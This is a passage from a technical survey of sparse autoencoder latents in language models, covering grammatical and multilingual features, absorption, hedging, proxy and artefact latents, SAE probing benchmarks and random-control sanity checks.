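Pythia's plural latents also split the category by meaning. One is most active on words for people and organisations, such as "women" and "companies", another on objects such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion. Eight embedding latents passed the test for sentences like "The man that the dog sees". Their strengths in the plural-to-singular direction add up to 3.6, so their effects must overlap a lot. The two larger models, Gemma and Llama, had only three and two such latents for the same type of sentence.

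The gradient screen was unreliable. For sentences like "The man that the dog", it missed two of three early-layer latents that had a strong effect when Solinsky and Pakhomov changed them by a realistic amount. It also missed important embedding latents in the larger models, so they tested all 16,384 latents in Gemma's SAE and all 32,768 in Llama's.

One latent had a strong effect on the output even though the model doesn't normally use it that way. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set latent 4:mlp:961 to a high value at the end of "The man that the dog sees", Pythia strongly favoured plural verbs. In ordinary runs, however, the latent's activation followed the number of the second noun (here "dog"), while the next verb has to agree with the first ("man"). Steering alone would have made it seem that Pythia uses the latent for this agreement. Swapping natural activations between two sentences avoids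 this mistake, because a latent with the same activation in both has no effect when swapped.

Another latent, 4:attn:429, is one cause of a grammatical error in Pythia. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but the model often favours the plural. The latent spreads the grammatical number of "boys" to the tokens that follow, and removing it from the last token strengthened the model's preference for singular verbs.

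Solinsky and Pakhomov also reported a negative result, from SAEs they trained on the vectors that attention uses to decide which tokens to read from. In one attention head, they ablated each latent in turn and measured how much this weakened the link between a plural-noun latent and a plural-verb latent. The link weakened by more than half for about 11.0% of the latents, but also for 11.6% of random directions. Without this comparison, they might have reported over a hundred latents as important.

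### The same category in many languages

In Pythia, one latent that promotes plural verbs such as "are" and "have" also promotes the French "sont", the Portuguese "são" and the Italian "hanno". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied latents shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, trained for 23 languages.

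The team used sentences in those 23 languages with grammatical labels for every word. For each language and category, such as gender in French, they trained a logistic regression on the model's middle-layer activations, summed over the tokens. They then used attribution patching to estimate each latent's effect on the output of this probe:

effect ≈ (slope of the probe's output with respect to zᵢ) × (change in zᵢ)

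The change in zᵢ is the difference between the latent's activations on the original input and a reference input. Brinkmann and colleagues averaged the slope over several points between the two, which is usually more accurate.

Researchers normally use attribution patching to estimate effects on the model's own output. Here the probe and the SAE use the same layer, so the model's later layers do not affect the score. Because the probe is linear, the slope is w·dᵢ, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction. The selection score therefore measures how strongly a latent contributes to a linear prediction of the category, much as a probe weight does.

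The slope has one advantage over the weights of a probe trained on latents, which is that two latents with the same decoder direction get the same slope instead of dividing a weight between them. As with those weights, a latent for an unrelated property can still get a high score, because w may partly correct for that property.

For each language and category, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 latents with the largest effects. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to half, measured as the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For two lists of 32, this means up to about 21 shared latents. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 of the studied languages that have grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, and most of the SAEs' training text was English, so the shared latents don't seem to require balanced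 multilingual training.

Some latents match more than one category. Masculine gender and singular number share 40.6% of their multilingual latents, compared with an average of 13.9% over all pairs of categories. This makes sense because many words, such as the French "il", mark both.

Next, the team ablated the latents that appeared in the lists of at least two languages. The probes' average performance on Llama fell to 61%, near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small group carries most of the information the probes use.

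However, the team had selected these latents for their effect on the same probes, so some fall in performance was almost guaranteed. The ablation is better evidence of how languages share the influential latents than of whether Llama relies on them to produce grammatical text.

A translation experiment tested the model's output more directly. For each of tense, gender and number, the team picked one multilingual latent whose activation pattern was easy to interpret. They set it to a multiple of its highest observed activation while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish (gender was left out for Turkish). The intervention succeeded if the probe labelled the new translation differently from the original one, for example as past instead of present tense.

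Intervening on one latent was often enough to change the target category, although for some categories it often failed. The labels from probes for the other categories rarely changed, so the successful interventions were quite specific. On more varied sentences, some interventions failed or produced nonsense, and the team had to tune the latent's activation for each category and language.

Brinkmann and colleagues also mention that some latents with a large effect on the probe had little effect on what the model wrote. The experiment therefore validates only a few latents that the team chose by hand, not the ranking as a whole.

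### Finding a language from its own text

A minimal pair isn't possible for a whole language, because translating a sentence from English to French changes nearly every word. Translations of the same sentence are the closest equivalent because they keep the meaning fixed, but they may be hard to get for less common languages.

Earlier searches usually compared several languages. For example, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues) introduced a score for how closely a latent is tied to a single language. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) compares real sentences with random tokens instead, so it doesn't need other languages.

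Suppose the target language is German. For each German sentence, LangFIR draws a sequence of about the same length at random from the model's vocabulary. It then calculates two numbers for every latent:

ρ_lang = share of German sentences in which the latent is active

ρ_rand = share of random sequences in which the latent is active

The method first keeps latents for which ρ_lang is at least τ, then removes those for which ρ_rand is also at least τ. Many latents are active on every German sentence because they respond to punctuation, spaces or other things found in any text. Random tokens also activate these latents, so the second step removes them.

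The first number is a latent's recall when any activation counts as a detection. The second is its false positive rate on random tokens, so LangFIR never measures precision against other languages. A latent that responds to grammatical text in any language could pass if random tokens didn't activate it.

The filter can also be quite loose. In their main analysis, Wong and colleagues used 100 sentences and set τ to 1, so a latent that was active on every German sentence and on 99 of the 100 random sequences would still pass. In practice, the comparison with random sequences removed almost all latents, usually leaving fewer than five for each language.

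Wong and colleagues checked how specific the strongest remaining latent was for English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. For every language except English, the latent was strongly active on that language and almost inactive on the other four.

English had few latents of its own, and even the strongest was barely active. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model mixes English with general concepts. The filter, which removes latents that are active on random sequences, might also be responsible. Llama's vocabulary contains many English words, so nearly every random sequence probably includes some, and the filter would remove a latent that recognises individual English words.

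An ablation supported the selection for the other languages. For each layer, Wong and colleagues removed the directions of the top two latents from the activations:

x′ = x − d(d·x)

Here d is the decoder direction scaled to length 1. This removes everything along d, including other latents' contributions, so it is a stronger intervention than setting one latent to zero. It made the model noticeably worse at predicting text in the target language but had little effect on other languages. For English, it changed almost nothing in most layers.

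For steering, they added the latents' decoder directions, weighted by average activation, to one layer of the model. The prompt asked for a translation from English without naming the target language. They scored the results by multiplying the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of how closely those outputs match a reference translation. These are the averages over 12 languages and three datasets:

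| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Best earlier method using only target-language text | 3.3 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Difference in mean activations, using parallel text | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

LangFIR performs much better than the other methods that use only target-language text, but only slightly better than the difference-in-means method. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need parallel sentences, and it worked about as well with only 10 sentences in the target language.

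For translation, naming the language in the prompt worked much better than LangFIR or the difference in means. It did worse when the model had to read an English passage and answer a question in another language. On that task it averaged 10.8, compared with 19.4 for LangFIR and 18.9 for the difference in means, because the model nearly always answered in English despite the instruction.

Without the random-token filter, the share of Llama's outputs in the right language fell by a factor of about 18, even after Wong and colleagues retuned the steering. The latents most active on German text are therefore a poor choice for producing German unless the researcher first removes those that are active on everything. Steering with a single latent that passed the filter worked nearly as well as steering with several.

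This result is much better than the one Haque and colleagues got with their three TopK latents for IGHJ4. The reason may be that a language affects almost every word, so adding a direction that favours German tokens is useful throughout the text, whereas a J gene determines only a short stretch of the antibody.

Even for languages, latents don't always capture what controls the output. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the layer 16 vector from prompts for translation into English switched most outputs to English and raised their score against the English reference by 28.5 points on chrF++, another measure of translation quality. A vector from an unrelated sentence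 worked just as well, so the vector carried a general signal for English rather than the content of the sentence.

Adding one direction, the difference between the average vectors, had almost the same effect, but Qian and Scherrer found no set of SAE latents that reproduced it. A search limited to latents would have missed this signal, even though it is linear and has a large effect.

Latents in later layers had the opposite problem. They clearly distinguished between related target languages, but changing them at the last token of the prompt didn't change the language of the output. The model may still have gotten the target language from earlier tokens, so changing the same latents at every position might have an effect.

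### Parts of speech in an artificial language

Natural text makes it hard to know which categories a model has to represent. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial languages with known rules. One was a simplified English with six parts of speech and ten words for each. One of its rules is that a noun must follow every adjective. The model trained on this language generated grammatical sentences more than 99% of the time.

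The team inspected the latents by hand, guessed what each one detected, and measured the correlation between its activation and the guessed category. The highest correlations were 0.999 for adverbs, 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs and 0.932 for conjunctions.

Steering with these latents failed. If the model used the adjective latent to predict the next word, a high activation should have produced more nouns. Menon and colleagues applied each of 11 values at every token, ranging from the latent's largest observed magnitude to the negative of that magnitude. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences changed visibly. Interventions on other part-of-speech latents gave similar results.

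In a language of arithmetic expressions, one latent had a correlation of 0.972 with whether the sequence needed exactly one more expression to be complete. Menon and colleagues changed this latent's value while the model finished sequences that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions. The change again had no effect, and the model produced the correct number of expressions each time.

These results show that a nearly perfect correlation doesn't guarantee any effect on the output. However, the SAEs may have made an effect unusually hard to find. The SAEs that contained the part-of-speech latents were hardly sparse, since they allowed 128 latents to be active for a vector of only 128 numbers. The model's prediction could have stayed the same because other latents carried the same information.

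The team also trained these SAEs without fixing the length of the decoder directions. If a direction is very short, even the latent's highest activation adds almost nothing to the model's activations. It would help to know how far each intervention moved the activation vector, and whether a random change of the same size had any effect.

Menon and colleagues tried to solve the problem by adding a term to the SAE's training loss. Let l₁ and l₂ be the lists of latent activations for two tokens in the same sequence, and let g(l) be the model's scores for the next word when it continues from l. For a random λ between 0 and 1, the new term is the average squared difference between

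g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

The SAE therefore has to learn latents for which a partial change in activation produces a matching partial change in the output. With this loss, the team found latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected, but strong interventions still made most sentences ungrammatical.

Menon and colleagues found no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. They think this is because the new loss is zero when g is linear, so it favours latents whose effects pass through the nearly linear MLP instead of through attention. In their simplified English, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb is always the same, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, and the model needs attention to determine which it is. The loss also failed to produce useful latents for the arithmetic language,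 where the model has to keep count of what came before.

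## High-scoring latents that do not stand for the concept

In their artificial languages, Menon and colleagues knew every rule, so they could be fairly sure what a latent with a high correlation was detecting. With natural data, a latent can agree closely with the labels without standing for the concept. There are four common reasons for this, illustrated here with the concept "this text is French":

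| Problem | What the latent detects | Precision | Recall | Probe weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | one part of the concept, such as French news | high | low | often large, because no other latent covers that part |
| Absorption | the concept, except where a more specific latent covers it | high | reduced by gaps | large for the general latent, often small or zero for the specific ones |
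| Proxy | something that accompanies the concept, such as mentions of Paris | lower if the proxy often occurs without the concept | lower if the concept often occurs without the proxy | large if no latent matches the concept better |
| Artefact | a flaw in the dataset, such as French texts that all end in a full stop | high in this dataset only | high in this dataset only | large |

Splitting and absorption lower a latent's F1, so they mostly lead researchers to underestimate what the SAE contains. Proxies and artefacts are more dangerous because they can raise both precision and recall.

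### Splitting: two latents for the letter L

*A is for Absorption* uses a concept whose labels are certain, the first letter of a token. Each prompt gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word. For each of the 26 letters, the team trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word, then picked the latent in each SAE whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Choosing the latent by training a probe that uses only one latent gave similar results.

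In one SAE for layer 0, two latents matched the probe for L. Latent 7112 activates on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". If 70% of the L tokens in a test set were lowercase and both latents had perfect precision, the F1 score would be 0.82 for latent 7112 and 0.46 for latent 7657. A probe would give both latents large weights, as with the latents for French news and French poetry.

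Splits were detected by adding latents to a k-sparse probe one at a time and counting a split whenever a new latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. In clear cases such as L, the second latent raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, but for N it made little difference. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active latents per token.

Splitting is easy to handle once you notice it, because each part has a clear meaning and a group of latents can cover the whole concept. Separate latents for upper and lower case may even be more useful than one latent for both.

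### Absorption: a latent for S that misses "short"

Latent 6510 in a layer 3 SAE has an F1 of 0.81 and looks like a detector for words that start with S. It activates on nearly all the S words in a sample prompt but not on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead.

Latent 1085 also carries information about the first letter. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe's direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large as latent 6510's usual activation, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's choice of letter far more than ablating any other latent did. Removing the part of its decoder direction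 along the probe's direction before the ablation eliminated this effect.

This happens because SAEs are trained to use few latents. Suppose that f₀ ("starts with S") and f₁ ("short") are perpendicular directions of length 1, and f₁ is present only when f₀ is. With one latent for each direction, reconstructing the word "short" takes two activations of 1, which add up to 2. If the second latent's direction is instead (f₀ + f₁)/√2, a single activation of √2 ≈ 1.41 reconstructs the word perfectly. The sparsity penalty is therefore smaller if the "short" latent absorbs "starts with S" and the general latent stays off. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it can activate another latent in place of the general one and so reduce its error.

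An experiment with a small SAE trained on artificial activations confirmed this. Feature f₀ was present in 25% of inputs and feature f₁ in 5%. When the two were independent, the SAE recovered both perfectly. When f₁ occurred only with f₀, the latent for f₀ stopped activating whenever f₁ was present.

In that experiment, both latents have a precision of 1. The general latent has a recall of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. The absorbing latent has a recall of only 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33, below the prevalence baseline of 0.4. However, an unpenalised linear regression for f₀ would give the general latent a weight of 1 and the absorbing latent a weight of 0.71, because the absorbing latent fills the gap where the general latent doesn't fire. In a real SAE, hundreds of specific latents might each fill one small gap, and a penalty would push most of their weights close to zero.

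To measure absorption in real SAEs, the team looks at tokens whose letter the probe classifies correctly but on which all the latents for that letter are off. They count a token as a case of absorption if one latent has a much larger ablation effect than any other and its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

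This rate is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the concept together or where the general latent is only weakly active. It also can't be used after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token. The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for two other language models. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or with fewer active latents per token.

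### Hedging: two properties mixed in one latent

Using a smaller SAE to avoid absorption causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated properties.

Take the same two properties, but give the SAE only one latent. If its direction is exactly f₀, it loses f₁ completely, so the average squared error is 0.05. If d is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1, the error is

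0.30 − [0.20 × (d·f₀)² + 0.05 × (d·f₀ + d·f₁)²]

The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when d contains 0.24 times as much of f₁ as of f₀, so the SAE gets a lower error by learning a mixture. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, the latent's similarity to the rarer property was about a quarter of its similarity to the common one, which matches this calculation.

Hedging can occur even when neither property implies the other. If two properties tend not to occur together and only one has a latent, that latent includes a negative amount of the other. If they tend to occur together, a strong sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing, because a mixed latent is also active when the property without its own latent occurs alone. Those extra activations lower the latent's precision at low thresholds, but a higher threshold may remove them.

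To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the added latents. If an old latent had partly represented a feature that lacked its own latent, its direction should shift along the directions of the new latents. They subtracted the shift expected along random directions. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it didn't reach zero even with 65,536.

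Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training small nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. Each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it is more prone to hedging. The same may be true of the first latents in the Ordered SAE that Haque and colleagues used for antibodies. A low-numbered latent associated with IGHJ4 could also partly represent features that tend to occur with that gene.

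### SAE probes against strong baselines

Despite these problems, a classifier might work better with a few imperfect latents than with thousands of raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study led by Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, tests this on 113 datasets with yes/no labels. The tasks range from identifying basketball players to judging whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

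The team mostly used layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The competing methods were ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the model's raw activations.

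Each method was evaluated by AUC, the probability that the method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

The team chose the best competing method for each dataset using validation data and recorded its test score. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the choice. The difference in test scores measures how much SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods. This procedure avoids the bias towards SAEs that would come from trying many of them and reporting whichever did best on the test set.

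With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This isn't surprising, because an SAE loses some information and there was enough data to train a good probe without it. The team therefore also tested four harder conditions:

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
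| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with test texts unlike the training texts | often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

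SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of datasets. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's maximum activation over all tokens. When Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did the same, the win rate rose to 19.6%.

But that comparison was unfair because the competing probes still used only the last token. The team then trained a raw-activation probe that learns how much weight to give each token. When both methods could use either the pooled or the last-token version, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

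The team describes the pooled experiment as covering 60 datasets, but none of the three percentages is possible with 60 datasets or with 113. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, or twice those numbers out of 92. If the total was 46, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of only five datasets. The case against SAE probes rests more on the average results in the table, which the team largely reproduced on Llama-3.1-8B. The abstract of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, reaches the same conclusion.

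Newer SAE designs didn't clearly help either. Probe scores rose slightly across eight designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes on shifted data. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did significantly worse too, which suggests that the SAE had discarded part of the concept.

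Some latents may still stand for their concepts, because even perfect latents might give a probe only a small advantage if the concept is already easy to read from the raw activations. But the results are evidence against treating a latent as a reliable detector just because it has a clear interpretation.

### Proxies: "living room" in English and French

The same study looked at the best single latent for each dataset. For detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, this was latent 122774, which had an AUC of 0.99 and appeared to respond to mentions of living rooms. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French.

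GPT-4o then translated the phrase into 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. It therefore seems to detect an English expression that is nearly always present when someone mentions a living room in English text.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the concept. The latent is an excellent detector of the English phrase "living room", but it is a proxy for the idea of a living room, or one part of a split concept if the SAE has other latents for that idea in French and German. Its F1 on English text would be the same in all these cases, so the researcher has to decide beforehand whether the concept includes other languages.

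Other latents in the study are easier to recognise as proxies. The best latent for fake news (AUC 0.97) responds to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations. It would probably miss an invented story about a celebrity's divorce and wrongly flag an accurate report about conspiracy theorists. The best latent for questions about causes (AUC 0.95) responds to questions that begin with "Why".

A proxy can also be negatively correlated with the concept. The best latent for predicting whether a historical figure was male responds to references to women. It had an AUC of 0.89 because the probe could give it a negative weight. Someone who ranks latents by AUC without checking the sign of the weight could mistake it for a latent for men. Keeping only latents with positive weights would exclude it.

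Proxy latents get large probe weights when the SAE has no better latent for the concept. If a better one exists, the proxy's weight depends on whether it adds predictive information that the better latent lacks. So in a probe for fake news, a large weight on a latent for conspiracy theories could mean that the model represents fake news mainly through its topics, or only that the SAE failed to learn a more general latent.

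### Artefacts: full stops and AI authorship

In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Latent 105150 had an AUC of 0.82 on this task. It activates mostly on full stops and other punctuation, although it was automatically described as responding to numerical data and measurements.

The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Because the probes used only the last token, this difference was enough to give the latent a high score. The difference probably reflects how the texts were collected or trimmed, and the latent would be useless on texts that end the same way.

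Latent 106376 is an even clearer case. It had an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks, each involving a different category of news, but the team found that it was detecting text length. One latent can't stand for all three categories if they don't overlap. The latent probably scored well because the positive and negative examples in each dataset had different lengths.

This latent also had a perfect AUC on a fourth task, which, judging by its name, is to classify whether a text is short. Length seems to be the concept itself in that task, so the same latent can match the concept in one dataset and be an artefact in another.

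### When the labels are wrong

The missing Nudix label in Swiss-Prot was a single error, but some datasets contain many. Latent 369585 appears to activate on ungrammatical sentences, yet its AUC was only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical looked ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

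The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and used the majority vote as the corrected label. By this standard, 25% of the original labels were wrong. When CoLA's creators had people check the labels, the disagreement rate was 13%.

On the sentences whose labels the vote overturned, the single latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, and that probe did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations. This makes sense if the larger probes had learned some of the label errors.

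But the latent isn't more accurate at classifying grammar overall. All three classifiers and the original labels had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels. If the latent was right more often on the mislabelled sentences, it must have been right less often on the rest. For example, if all of them were 75% accurate and the latent was right on about 60% of the mislabelled quarter, it would be right on only about 80% of the correctly labelled sentences.

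The corrected labels may also contain errors. One of the five strongest disagreements was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but grammatical. The latent may partly be a proxy that responds to strange word order.

### Testing on shifted data

A simple way to check for a proxy or an artefact is to test the latent on data where the suspected shortcut no longer works, such as the French translations used for latent 122774. It helps to test a probe on raw activations at the same time, because if the probe also fails, the new examples may just be harder, or the model may represent the concept differently there.

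The team also tested whether proxies among the latents explained why SAE probes did badly on shifted data. For three tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest mean difference and had a language model describe them. Another model, o1, ranked the latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. The team then compared probes on all eight latents with probes on only the top-ranked ones.

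Keeping just one latent raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. The results for the third task, recognising politicians, are unclear. The preprint's main text describes a change of 0.077 after pruning as an increase, but then concludes that the task needs all eight latents. The change was probably a decrease, since pruning failed according to the appendix.

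The gains were small compared with the fall in performance on shifted data. For "living room", even the most relevant latent reached only 0.64. So the failure of relevant latents to generalise was a larger problem than irrelevant latents misleading the probe.

The ranking by description wasn't very reliable either. o1 placed latent 51330, described as responding to laboratory equipment, last of the eight for "living room", but it had the highest AUC on the French sentences, at 0.648. With 300 test sentences split evenly between the classes, chance alone would move an AUC by about 0.03, so this doesn't show that latent 51330 was better than latent 122774, but it does show that a plausible description didn't guarantee a higher AUC.

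Testing on shifted data can't rule out a proxy that accompanies the concept in both datasets. A fall in the score also doesn't identify its cause, since a split latent, a proxy or an artefact could each have produced the same fall from 0.99 to 0.64.

### Using matched negatives

Another check is to keep the positive examples and choose negative examples that share the suspected shortcut. For the AI-authorship task, this means matching human and AI texts by their final character. For "living room", it could mean adding sentences about dining rooms.

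Suppose a latent is on exactly when a text ends in a full stop, as 82% of AI texts and 18% of human texts do. If the classes are equally large, its F1 and AUC are both 0.82. If 82% of the human texts also ended in a full stop, the latent would be on equally often in both classes. Its F1 would then fall to 1.64/2.64 = 0.62, below the baseline of 0.67, and its AUC would fall to 0.5.

Minimal pairs and the edited images that Klotz and colleagues used are stricter forms of matching. Matching the positives also works well for detecting splitting and absorption. Comparing "short" with "shore" and "shout" would quickly reveal the gap in latent 6510.

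However, matching only controls for the properties the researcher thought of. AI and human texts with matched endings could still differ in length or topic. Matching can also make the negative examples too narrow. If every negative example for fake news is about conspiracies, the test no longer measures how useful the latent would be on ordinary news.

### Reading the disagreements

The cases where a latent's activations don't match the labels are often more informative than its strongest activations. For false negatives, you can check which other latents are active. If a few broad latents cover them, the concept has probably split. If each false negative has its own specific latent, such as one for "short", absorption is more likely. False positives can show that the latent tracks a proxy for the concept, and both kinds of mismatch can reveal labelling errors.

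A latent's strongest activations can be misleading, especially after a language model has summarised them. Latent 50817 was automatically described as responding to names of researchers and scientific authors, but it identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99. Its top examples may have included many Italian names.

Disagreements between a latent and the labels are less helpful for finding artefacts that run through the whole dataset. For example, if a latent detects text length and still gets every example right, there are no errors to read. People may also be too quick to accept that a label is wrong when they already believe the latent is right, so it is better for them to judge the examples without seeing its activations.

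These checks can be done without an SAE. The team also found the full-stop problem using the AI-authorship probe, which was trained on raw activations. They ran it over about 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was most active on punctuation. Logistic regression on raw activations also revealed the labelling errors in CoLA.

Kantamneni and Engels say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that existing tools for browsing SAE latents made these dataset problems considerably easier to find. They also think their method without an SAE could miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important. Smith and colleagues also used SAE probes to find spurious correlations in their dataset quickly, though they think they could have found them without SAEs given more time. Checking a dataset may be one of the better uses of a targeted search, because the latents you want to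 find there are the ones that don't stand for the concept.

### Random and shuffled controls

Some high scores come from the method itself, and random controls can help detect them. A researcher can shuffle the labels or the model's weights. They can also randomise part of the SAE to test whether the match depends on what the SAE learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses three controls of this kind. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains only the encoder and biases. The second lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The third fixes the encoder directions and trains the activation thresholds and the decoder.

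They trained these on Gemma-2-2B alongside ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents. The headline results were close:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probes on a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's factual answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful latents. The third row is the most worrying for a targeted search, because it suggests that an SAE can get a good probe score with much less training than you would expect.

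But these controls are far from fully random. When only the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, which is all F1 depends on. The control with partly movable directions also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, which is about as close as latent 6510 was to the probe for S. The explained variance in the table seems to come from this control.

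The control with a fixed encoder is the most relevant one for F1, because fixing the encoder largely determines before training which inputs activate each latent. Klotz and colleagues randomised the whole SAE and found that F1 was clearly lower than for trained SAEs. The two results are compatible if training either the encoder or the decoder is enough to recover much of the score.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Yet one type, TopK, recovered only 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three still recovered almost none.

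If real SAEs behave similarly, many rare concepts will have no latent of their own. A targeted search will still return a best match for each one, which may well be a proxy or a latent for something more common. That latent could easily beat every random control, because it has still learned to detect a real pattern in the text, such as full stops.

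## Whether predictive latents control the model's output

Changing a latent may not affect the model's output, even when the latent represents its concept. Haque and colleagues observed this when they steered with latents that predicted IGHJ4, as did Menon and colleagues with part-of-speech latents in an artificial language. Both teams had chosen their latents using only activations and labels. Mathematically, a score based only on these cannot guarantee that changing a latent will affect the output.

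### Models that no score can tell apart

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a very small example. Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates that are equal on every natural input, so h = (x, x), and the model's output is the second coordinate. A linear probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. Raising only the first coordinate by 1 would leave the output unchanged, rather than raise it by 1 as the slope suggests, because the output depends only on the second coordinate.

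Now take a second model whose output is the first coordinate, h₁. On natural inputs, its activations and outputs are the same as the first model's, but the effect is 1. In a third model with the output 3h₁ − 2h₂, the effect is 3. F1, correlation and probe weights are identical for all three models, so we can't use them to determine the effect. More natural inputs wouldn't help, because the two coordinates are always equal on them.

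The general result needs some notation. Let F(h) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, and let Δ(h) be the edit, meaning the change that an intervention makes to h. This edit is the same on every input for steering, but for ablation it depends on how active the latent is. The intervention attribution is the average first-order effect of the edit:

α = average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

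The gradient ∇F(h) gives the rate at which the output changes along each coordinate of h. (This α is unrelated to the steering strength in the earlier formula.)

Let V be the space spanned by the differences between natural activation vectors, and let u⊥ be the part of the average edit that is perpendicular to V. Pick any natural activation vector h₀ and any number t, and replace F with

F_t(h) = F(h) + t u⊥ · (h − h₀)

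For every natural input, h − h₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero and no score changes. But the attribution changes by t‖u⊥‖². If u⊥ is nonzero, some choice of t gives the attribution any real value, so activations and labels determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

How much this matters depends on how much of the edit lies outside V. In the prompt groups that Guo and colleagues tested, the median share outside V was over 99.9% for steering, largely because the groups were small. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, while the models' activation vectors have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. A search over a hundred thousand varied examples might cover nearly every direction, in which case the strict argument would no longer apply.

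The argument also wrongly treats the model as unknown. A researcher who can run the model can compute ∇F with one backward pass per prompt, which gives the information missing from the scores.

### Where the prediction goes wrong

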